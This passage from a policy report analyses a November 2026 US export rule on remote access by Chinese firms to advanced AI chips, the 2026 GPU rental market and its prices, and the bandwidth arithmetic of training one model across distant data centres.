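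Two smaller steps followed in 2026. The January rule on H200 sales to China required Chinese buyers to screen their own users for unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026). BIS also issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Its controls already required a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, so a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore could not freely buy them, but it could still rent them. On 4 June China's commerce ministry criticised an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The ministry may have been referring to this guidance.

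In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS control access to chips through cloud services as well as shipments of the chips. It had not become law when BIS acted in November, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it first.

### How the rule reaches a chip that stays where it is

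The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its own rule on 15 November 2026 and published it on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, though the public still had 60 days to comment. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI). WilmerHale takes that unusual credit as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule at all.

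The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies from restricted countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is the American measure of a chip's performance, and aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips involved.

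That would not cover chips already in Malaysia, because nothing is shipped when a Chinese company logs in to them. BIS instead uses its "transfer (in-country)" category, which already applied when, for example, one Malaysian company sold a controlled chip to another. The new rule also counts a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as a transfer. An operator that takes on a large Chinese tenant therefore needs a licence, even if the chips stay in the same rack and it had no part in importing them. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

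The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is headquartered in one of these places, so the Singapore shell company through which Alibaba rented chips in Malaysia would count as Chinese.

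BIS also applies the rule to indirect use. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the preamble covers a customer from an unrestricted country that provides models to a Chinese company, trains them for one or takes part in such training. Read literally, that might include a Singaporean developer that sells the same model worldwide and has a few Chinese customers.

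An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a tenant's chips over several buildings, because the rule counts the chips in "linked data centers" together. It defines these as sites connected so that they "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The link can be digital, so the buildings don't have to be close together. A tenant that rents small blocks from unrelated operators and connects them itself is harder to classify, though it would also have to solve the engineering problems of training across distant sites.

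### Checking the customer's customers

Since the licence requirement depends on what the chip seller knows, a seller might prefer not to ask. BIS has tried to discourage this. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and under the new rule BIS expects sellers to obtain details of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its own customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide these details, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping.

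This should make arrangements like that of the Tokyo operator Datasection hard to continue. If Nvidia or a server maker accepted Datasection's refusal to name its final customer, BIS would presume that the supplier knew the customer was prohibited.

Operators that already serve large Chinese tenants have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and a pending application will not be enough. BIS will judge applications case by case. This is more generous than its policy on direct sales, for which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a presumption of denial with a limited exception for weaker chips. BIS could therefore, in principle, let ByteDance rent chips that it would not let the company buy.

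Chinese companies can also rent chips for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, such as the next video in a social media feed. The systems must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose, and must not generate text, images, software or other new content. The tenant's name and the amount of computing power must also be reported to BIS. Katten points out that the exemption contradicts the rule's preamble, which gives operators serving such systems only 90 days before they too need a licence.

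Even without that contradiction, the exemption would be hard to enforce. The same cluster could recommend videos during the day and train a chatbot at night, and its operator might not notice.

### Licences for five countries

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, regardless of who will use them or for what purpose. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal in these countries. It will consider each country's own export controls and cooperation with American enforcement, and it can add more countries.

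Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents, including the parties, their parent companies, the product, its TPP and the quantity. If BIS compares these reports with what inspectors find in the data centres, it should be more likely to notice missing chips than it was with Megaspeed.

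Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. This requirement is probably less of a change, because chips for most of the Middle East already needed a licence before the Diffusion Rule.

### The threshold in chips

To find a chip's TPP, multiply the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A B200 can perform about 2,250 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, which gives 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. The number of chips that add up to 12,000,000 is then

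12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 for the H100, and

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.33 for the B200.

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s or 333 B200s without a licence. Press reports give two different limits, both correct, because they count different chips. The Vanguard USA repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750 chips, meaning H100s or H200s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

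| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The limit is low compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts, while 758 H100s draw only about one megawatt before cooling. Because the limit is a fixed amount of computing power, a Chinese company will be able to rent fewer chips with each faster generation.

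A tenant just below the threshold could still do useful work. Under the assumptions used earlier for the rented clusters, 333 B200s could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in a little over five months, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips 53 years.

All the large rentals described earlier are far above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Jakarta have about 83 million TPP, which is seven times the threshold. The 15,000 chips in Datasection's deals would be 45 times the threshold if one Chinese tenant used them all, and the 36,000 chips that ByteDance and Aolani planned in Malaysia would be 108 times the threshold. Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents in total. To keep renting that many without licences, they would need to spread them across more than 1,300 data centres with no links between them.

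### Three Chinese customers

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou rents 200 B200s from a Japanese operator. The chips total 7.2 million TPP, so the operator needs no licence under section 744.24 if the start-up is its only Chinese customer. If a second Chinese company rents another 200, the total rises to 14.4 million. WilmerHale's description of the rule implies that BIS adds all such customers together, so the operator would need a licence. Katten describes the threshold as applying to a single company, and advises operators to keep count for each group of related customers. Until BIS settles this, a cautious operator will use the combined total, and may turn the second company away.

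The start-up could also have trouble with an older rule. BIS now says that its 2023 controls already required a licence if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. Because that test depends on the tenant's share rather than the number of chips, the start-up might be safer with 200 chips in a large data centre than with 200 in a small one that it nearly fills.

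The rule is a much bigger problem for a large tenant in Malaysia. If Aolani wants to install 36,000 B200s for ByteDance, its supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia and Aolani is a Singaporean company, and also because ByteDance will use them. For chips that are already running, Aolani has to get a licence by 17 February if it provides more than the threshold amount. An American operator such as Oracle could import the same chips into Johor without a country licence, but it would still need permission to rent them to ByteDance.

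BIS could not turn off Aolani's chips if the company ignored the deadline. It threatens "future export restrictions" instead, and it can put a company on the Entity List, which bars suppliers from shipping controlled American goods to it without a licence. That threat is serious for an operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips, but it may be less persuasive to one that has a single Chinese tenant with years left on the lease and no plans to expand.

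The rule doesn't cover the third customer, a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. National Law Review points out that section 744.24 restricts only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip that stays in Virginia has undergone none of these. Some summaries suggest otherwise because the section applies to data centres in "any destination worldwide", but a note in the rule refers to the "foreign data center", and the preamble refers to data centres outside the United States. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) also says the control applies to non-American data centres.

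So ByteDance could in principle lose its chips in Johor and rent the same number in Virginia without a licence under this section. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap by giving BIS power over access itself. In the meantime, the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would at least require cloud providers to identify who is behind such a customer, including anyone who owns a quarter of it or more.

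### Does BIS have the authority?

The case for controlling rentals is that if Chinese companies shouldn't have Blackwell chips because of what they could train on them, it makes little sense to let them train the same models on the same chips in Johor. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had "been exploiting for years". Some critics accept that aim but doubt that BIS can pursue it without a new law.

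WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, and BIS had said for years that remote computing was not an export. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power.

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", which is fairly convincing for new shipments. The government can already block a chip's export because of what the buyer will do with it, and that could include renting it to a Chinese company. The argument is weaker for chips exported years ago, because BIS has to count a new login as a transfer. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition would require existing operators to get a licence.

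BIS's weakest claim is that many of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. It encourages companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. But it had twice advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and in 2023 it was still asking the public about the risks of cloud rental. A company that signed a lease in 2024 could reasonably say that it had no warning. It may still be reluctant to sue BIS, because BIS also decides whether it gets more chips.

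### Costs and side effects

The rule creates work even for operators that have never had a Chinese customer, because they must be able to prove it. Katten advises data centres to investigate who owns their customers, ban resale to restricted companies in their contracts and reserve the right to audit and disconnect tenants. It advises lenders to make similar checks before financing a project. Small operators fall below the main threshold. One with 300 B200s could not exceed it even if every customer were Chinese. For large operators, the extra cost is probably modest next to the price of the chips, and most of the computing power at issue is in a few big leases. The hardest cases will be customers that resell capacity or provide models to companies the operator has never heard of.

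Chinese customers might also turn to Chinese chips, which would help Huawei and reduce Nvidia's sales. They couldn't switch quickly, because they rent almost as much computing power as Chinese chipmakers will add in 2026, and nearly all of those chips would presumably have found buyers anyway. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would replace the rented chips faster, if Beijing let them in. The objection is stronger over several years, because the rule gives developers a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, which they have little reason to do while they have long leases on Nvidia's.

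Cutting off rentals could also deprive the United States of intelligence, because a company that rents out chips can learn something about what its customers are doing. But most of the known providers are not American, and some deal with intermediaries, so BIS had apparently learned little from the rentals. It should learn more from the new licence applications and reports. Any customers that switch to data centres in Virginia will also be easier to watch, which may discourage them from switching.

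### How China, Nvidia and Malaysia responded

China objected on 17 November, days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and promised unspecified countermeasures if it "insists" on the restrictions (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). China can retaliate, as it showed in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare-earth metals. But the threat was conditional, and the deadline for existing operators comes well after the summit, so the two governments had time to bargain over licences.

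China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law to dealings between Chinese companies and companies in other countries. That is a fair description of how the rule works. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* also quotes Chen Hong, an academic in Shanghai, who considered the rule hasty and blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between American departments. The article cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed the rule through.

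Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule and its timing to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier amid a scandal that also involved Megaspeed. Nvidia announced its unexplained halt to H200 shipments the day after BIS filed the rule.

Nvidia can probably bear the loss of the rental business. At the price Aolani agreed to pay, about $69,000 per B200, all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would have cost roughly $30 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in more than three times that in a quarter.

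Malaysia had begun to tighten its own oversight the week before the rule appeared, when its trade minister set out a disclosure plan for data centres. The plan may help Malaysian licence applicants, because BIS will consider how well each country controls its exports. BIS also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions. Even if Malaysia cooperates, its companies now need an American licence for every advanced chip they install at home, while American competitors operating there only have to make sure that their suppliers file monthly reports for the same chips.

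## Whether there is spare capacity to rent

When a Malaysian operator loses its Chinese tenant, the operator has chips to rent out and the tenant needs chips elsewhere. How quickly either finds a match depends on how much AI compute is free and how many others want it. A European company is a simpler example than ByteDance because American export rules don't block it. Suppose a company in Lyon decides in 2026 that it needs 4,000 advanced chips for a year and has reserved none.

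### Prices, waiting times and terms

A year earlier the company would have had plenty of choice. Amazon cut its H100 price by about 44 percent in June 2025, according to *H100 Rental Prices Compared*, by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. By late 2025 Amazon and Google charged around $3 to $4 an hour per H100, and some smaller cloud providers charged less than $2. Most observers expected prices to keep falling as the newer Blackwell chips arrived.

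The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Renting 4,000 chips all year, or about 35 million chip-hours, would cost $60 million at the October price and $82 million at the March price.

By then the company might not have found the chips at any price. SemiAnalysis, which both studies and arranges rentals, reported in April that every type of chip was sold out for on-demand use, meaning rental by the hour without a contract. Even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to find, and half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. A company that started looking in April could expect to wait until autumn, unless it took over chips that someone else was giving up.

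The Lyon company would also have had to commit to a minimum term, since most rental contracts run for at least six months. Large neoclouds want at least a year, prefer two or three, and like five best. During the shortage, some customers agreed to pay more than 20 percent in advance on contracts of four years or longer, which had been unusual. If the Lyon company signed for four years at $2.35 an hour, a 20 percent advance would be about $66 million.

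Published prices are a poor guide to spare capacity. Operators seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, the chips run out before the price moves. Published prices also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026 the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of neocloud transactions was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

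| Date | Chip and type of rental | Price per chip-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 |
| Early 2026 | B200 at Amazon, spot (Amazon can take it back at short notice) | $14 |
| October 2026 | H100, neocloud transactions | $2.74 |
| October 2026 | H100 at Amazon, prepaid block | $5.97 |
| November 2026 | H200, market rate | $6.53 |
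| November 2026 | Blackwell, small cluster at SpaceX | $10–12 |

The October Amazon price comes from IntuitionLabs. The November prices come from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on SemiAnalysis and The Information.

The increases varied a lot between chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the price tracker Ornn for rent increases since January of 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), on a Russian technology site, gives 143, 111 and 54 percent for the same chips, also citing Ornn. The Russian article may have confused two comparisons, because Asianet Newsable gives "9% to 143%" as the amount by which rents exceeded what normal depreciation would predict.

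Either way, the H200's rental price rose most. Its extra memory matters especially for running large models, so a company that only wants to train models may do better with H100s. The investor Tunguz reports that the premium for a B200 over an H200 shrank to 28 cents an hour in November 2025, when a lot of new supply reached the market, and was back to $1.80 by the second quarter of 2026.

The Lyon company would have found it much easier to rent chips in late November 2026. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and Ornn's index for the B300 was 24 percent below its mid-October level. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* cites a report by The Information that 59 percent of those at a trading event for chip contracts were sellers and 23 percent were buyers. Some of the sellers were AI companies trying to resell capacity they had rented. Chips were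 still expensive to rent, though. Parekh puts B200 rents 48 percent above their late-August level.

### What the AI laboratories have reserved

AI laboratories dominate the market for contracts of four to five years. SemiAnalysis reports that a single deal often covers 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That is six to twelve times what the Lyon company needs. SemiAnalysis says such deals make up "a very large proportion" of neocloud rentals but doesn't give a percentage. In many of these deals, a hyperscaler signs the lease and resells the capacity to the laboratory, because lenders trust the hyperscaler to pay.

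The laboratories have also begun renting on shorter contracts. They often renewed their H100 and H200 leases when these ended, which kept older chips off the market. Some customers renewed H100 leases at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some extended theirs to 2028.

The five leading developers held at most about half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and their share is probably growing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would then double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent in five.

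Some long contracts can be ended early. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for computing power from December 2026, but after early 2027 either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SemiAnalysis reported in November that Anthropic would probably give up about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was already offering to others from early 2027 at around $5 an hour. According to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), neither company has confirmed this, and Elon Musk says Anthropic wants more capacity. If SemiAnalysis is right, Anthropic will free more than twelve times as many chips as the Lyon company needs.

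### Why an open market can have nothing to offer

The Lyon company may rent from any operator that will accept it, but if every suitable chip is busy, it has to outbid another customer. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, all rented at $2.35 an hour, and the contract for 4,000 of them is about to end. The Lyon company offers $3 and gets them. The previous tenant now needs 4,000 chips. It can try to outbid someone else, but the total number of chips hasn't changed, so not every displaced buyer can find replacements this way.

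Rental prices may have to rise a long way before anyone gives up chips voluntarily. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost, so their users have little reason to stop using them. A tenant with three years left on its contract doesn't have to give up its chips, although SemiAnalysis has heard of tenants dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts.

More chips would solve the problem, but making them takes time. Barczentewicz (2026), in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, cites SemiAnalysis estimates that AI chips take about 60 percent of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027. TSMC can't expand quickly because it first needs more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house its machines, and these take years to build. High-bandwidth memory is also in short supply.

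Finished chips also need installing. The neocloud CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it began earning income from its hardware about three months after delivery, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. These times apply only if a building with enough electricity is ready, and preparing one takes much longer.

High prices can even slow the building of new capacity for a while. When memory prices jumped in early 2026, server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud operators then postponed or abandoned new clusters, just as customers were running out of chips to rent.

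### Replacing one cluster and replacing a country

Tencent's reported 15,000 B200s in Japan and Australia would be a large order for any single operator. By the measure in the American export rules, each is worth 36,000 ÷ 15,832 = 2.27 H100s, so the whole cluster is worth about 34,000 H100-equivalents. As a share of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, that is

34,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.17 percent.

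The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, as buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents, or some 36,000 a day. Tencent's cluster is therefore about one day's supply. If the law allowed it, a customer of that size could rent capacity in almost any country with large data centres, although in April 2026 it might have had to wait months.

A country is another matter. Suppose the United States, with 72 percent of the world's AI compute, withdrew from the market completely. That would leave 28 percent, most of it busy. Assume that a tenth of it is idle. This is only an assumption, and probably a generous one for April 2026. The idle chips would come to 2.8 percent of the original stock, and they could replace

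2.8 ÷ 72 = 3.9 percent

of what had gone.

| Assumed idle share outside the United States | Share of the loss replaced |
| --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 2 percent |
| 10 percent | 4 percent |
| 25 percent | 10 percent |
| 100 percent | 39 percent |

The last row assumes that every chip is idle, which doesn't happen in practice, but it shows that the result doesn't depend much on the idle share assumed. New chips wouldn't close the gap quickly either. The missing 72 percent would be about 14.4 million H100-equivalents, or thirteen months of the world's supply at the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them would have to come from American chip designers.

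This calculation assumes that everyone loses access to the American machines. If the US government cut off only foreign customers, American companies would keep working and the loss would be far smaller. If foreign customers use a tenth of the compute in the United States, which is again an assumption, they would lose 7.2 percent of the world's stock, and the idle 2.8 percent could replace 39 percent of that.

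But some of those idle chips might not be available to rent. China, with about 10 percent of the world's compute, might keep its chips, and the US government could extend its order to American operators abroad, who may run about half of the remaining 18 percent. If both happened, the idle chips still available would be less than 1 percent of the world's stock and would replace about 13 percent of what the foreigners had lost.

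### What it costs to change provider

Even a customer that finds free chips has to move. The most familiar cost is the fee that cloud companies charge for taking data out, and for AI training it is small. Assume a charge of 5 to 9 cents per gigabyte, in line with typical list prices at the big clouds. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so moving one costs $50,000 to $90,000. Renting 1,000 H100s for a month of 730 hours at $2.74 costs

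1,000 × 730 × $2.74 = $2.0 million.

The fee is 2.5 to 4.5 percent of that, or about the cost of renting the chips for 18 to 33 hours.

The EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, reduces the fee further. A cloud provider can charge a departing customer no more than its direct costs of the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it can charge nothing. The provider also can't require more than two months' notice. But the Act doesn't count penalties for ending a contract early as switching charges, and on a three-year lease these could be far larger than the data fee. The Act also doesn't guarantee that another provider will have chips available.

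Software can tie a customer to one family of chips. Programs written for Nvidia's chips usually need changes before they run well on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic uses all three, but it has the engineers to adapt its software. A smaller company will probably stay with Nvidia, as DeepSeek did after its trouble with Huawei's chips, which rules out renting any of Google's TPUs.

Moving from one set of Nvidia chips to another can also be slow, because the job may need tuning for the network that connects the new chips. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Barczentewicz, estimates that tuning a large training job for Amazon's own type of network can take weeks to months, while the better specialist clouds require almost no tuning. A month of tuning on 1,000 chips would cost $2 million in rent, at least twenty times the fee for moving a petabyte of data.

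The quality of the operator matters for the same reason. SemiAnalysis grades AI clouds from platinum down through gold, silver and bronze. It estimates that a large training job costs about 15 percent more in total at a silver-grade operator than at a gold-grade one charging the same hourly price, mainly because breakdowns and slow repairs waste computing time. In its example of running a finished model, the difference is less than 1 percent.

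Before any of this, the company's security staff have to approve the new operator, because it will hold the company's data and model. If they insist on a European owner, they will have few choices. Only three operators based in the EU have a grade of silver or better (Nebius in the Netherlands, Scaleway in France and Gcore in Luxembourg). In April 2026 the European Commission chose four providers for cloud services that met its sovereignty tests, and only one of them has a grade of silver or better. Barczentewicz uses these facts to argue against ownership rules, and his employer takes money from companies with a stake in the question. The grades come from SemiAnalysis, however, and they measure how well a cluster works, not who can control it.

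### Will high prices bring enough chips?

People who expect the market to solve the problem can point out that in 2026 prices rose, companies ordered more chips, and by November some operators were looking for customers. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. SpaceX alone plans to add about 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, several times what it expects to have at the end of 2026.

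The American rule on remote access may free more chips, as operators in Southeast Asia lose Chinese tenants or suppliers send new chips elsewhere. CafeF reports that the restrictions have already contributed to a surplus in some markets. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* quotes a Singapore company that struggled to attract enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

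Europe has some supply too. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese developer Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells there, at least twice what the Lyon company needs. Moonshot would be a rival for those chips, but perhaps a weak one, because one proposal would have made it pay 30 to 50 percent more in advance than a non-Chinese customer.

Others doubt that this will help anyone who needs a very large cluster, because the biggest buyers have already reserved the best capacity. Brockman still thinks the world has built far too little computing infrastructure. Musk says rents are falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising, sometimes steeply, for large complete clusters suited to training (IT之家, *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商*, 2026).

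Musk rents out both kinds, so he has an interest in saying his most valuable product is getting more expensive. New Street Research, an analysis firm, gives his account some support. It thinks SpaceX only lowered its prices for small customers to what Anthropic and Google were already paying, so the cut doesn't necessarily mean large clusters became cheaper. But an executive quoted by The Information said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Musk could still be right if those contracts were for small clusters, but the report doesn't give their size.

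The Lyon company's 4,000 chips fall just below Musk's dividing line, so by the end of 2026 the company could probably find that many within weeks if it could pay. A developer that has lost 20,000 chips is well above the line, and cheaper small clusters will help it only if it can use several of them together as one large cluster.

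## Dividing one training run among distant data centres

A developer that has lost 20,000 chips may find four clusters of 5,000 in four different cities. Whether these can train one model together depends on how much data they have to exchange, how often, and how fast the links between the cities are. They have to exchange data because all the chips are adjusting the same set of weights. Most cloud work doesn't have this constraint. An online shop can serve one customer from Dublin and another from Frankfurt, and the two data centres hardly need to communicate.

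Training on fewer chips for longer is practical only up to a point. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on 8 GPUs in 12 hours. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, took around two months on about 16,000 GPUs, and would have taken more than 300 years on eight of the same GPUs.

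### What the chips exchange

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the errors in its predictions and work out how to change every weight to reduce those errors. Engineers call this set of proposed changes the gradient. A large run uses data parallelism, in which many copies of the model each work on a different part of the batch. At the end of the step, the copies average their gradients and all apply the same change, so they stay identical.

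One copy of a large model is too big for a single chip. Engineers can give each chip some of the model's layers (pipeline parallelism) or divide the arithmetic inside a layer among several chips (tensor parallelism). Chips that share a layer have to combine partial results many times in each training step. Nvidia therefore considers tensor parallelism unsuitable between distant data centres and favours data and pipeline parallelism instead.

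The links inside a cluster are very fast. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that its developer trained on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip can send about 7,200 gigabits per second within its rack of 72, and 400 between racks. Delays also grow with distance. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that in Meta's largest cluster, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack as to reach a chip in the same rack, and 30 times as long to reach another building.

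Distance slows training most when chips exchange results often. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of optical fibre, so a round trip between sites 1,000 km apart takes 10 milliseconds. If chips that share layers have to exchange results 1,000 times in a step, one exchange after another, putting them 1,000 km apart would add 10 seconds to every step. Copies of the model that only average their gradients once per step would add perhaps a few hundredths of a second, so the amount of data the link can carry matters more for them than the delay.

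### The arithmetic for one trillion parameters

Take again the model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each. Its gradient has one number for every parameter, so it also fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If a step takes 10 seconds and two sites exchange gradients in every step, the link between them must carry

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10 = 1.6 trillion bits per second, or 1.6 terabits.

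The 100-gigabit link that could move the finished model in 160 seconds is 16 times too slow for these exchanges. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would need almost 27 minutes for each one, and the run would take about 160 times as long. Inside a cluster, four GB300s can send 1.6 terabits per second to other racks.

The 1.6 terabits per second is a minimum, because it assumes that the chips keep calculating while the data travels. If the chips had to wait and the developer accepted a 5 percent slowdown, each exchange would have to finish in half a second, which takes 32 terabits per second. Each site also sends more data as the number of sites grows. With a common method of averaging, it sends the size of the gradient multiplied by 2(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of sites. This multiplier is 1 for two sites and 1.5 for our developer's four clusters, which raises the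 minimum to 2.4 terabits per second.

### Companies that already train across several sites

Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre. According to the engineering notes *multicluster training*, each group of 4,096 TPUs held one copy of the model, and the groups synchronised their copies within and between data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* says it isn't clear how many sites Google used or how far apart they were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* says Google trained the later Gemini 2.5 in buildings near each other, and guesses that there were two to four.

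Meta's *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several, probably about ten kilometres apart. The links between buildings can carry an eighth to a third of what the chips could send if they all transmitted at once. That is enough because only 11 percent of the traffic leaves a building. Meta keeps tensor parallelism within one zone of a building and uses the long links for data parallelism. The chips can start sending the gradient of one layer while they are still calculating the next. Li and colleagues describe chip use as high.

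They expect training over longer distances to be harder. Regions may be more than 200 km apart, with lower-capacity links and delays of up to several milliseconds. In tests and simulations of various distances and models, they sped up training by as much as 65 percent by changing how they divided the work and ran the network. So if Meta ran training over longer links with its usual settings, it could waste a lot of chip time.

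Nvidia has tested a much longer distance. Epoch AI reports that in May 2025 the company trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to go further by linking large AI sites in different regions for training, including Fairwater in Wisconsin. According to Transformer, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has said that Microsoft signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. The contracts show that Microsoft takes the idea seriously, but they don't show how efficiently the linked sites train models, and the fibre presumably carries other traffic too.

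Epoch AI has worked out what a very large version would need, using 23 data centres beside underused gas power plants in the eastern United States, drawing 10 gigawatts in total and joined by 4,800 km of fibre. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, and each step would take about 5 seconds. The gradient would be 72 times the size of the one in our example, and Epoch AI wants each exchange to finish in a quarter of a second, so neighbouring sites would need links of 6,000 terabits per second. Sending the data would take about 190 milliseconds, and the distance would add 24 milliseconds. The run would take at most 5 percent longer than on one campus.

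Epoch AI puts the cost of this network at $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings. So distance is not a major technical obstacle for a company that can lay its own fibre. But the company needs permits along the whole route, and each link adds a possible point of failure. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they can't get enough electricity in one place. Crossing an ocean at this scale would be much harder, since MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what each link needs. Our one-trillion-parameter model would use less than 1 percent of that cable's capacity.

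None of this helps a tenant that needs chips next month, unless the operators it rents from have already linked their data centres. Four unrelated operators in four cities are unlikely to have terabits per second of spare network capacity between their sites. The American rule of November 2026 counts data centres linked in this way together.

### Exchanging results less often

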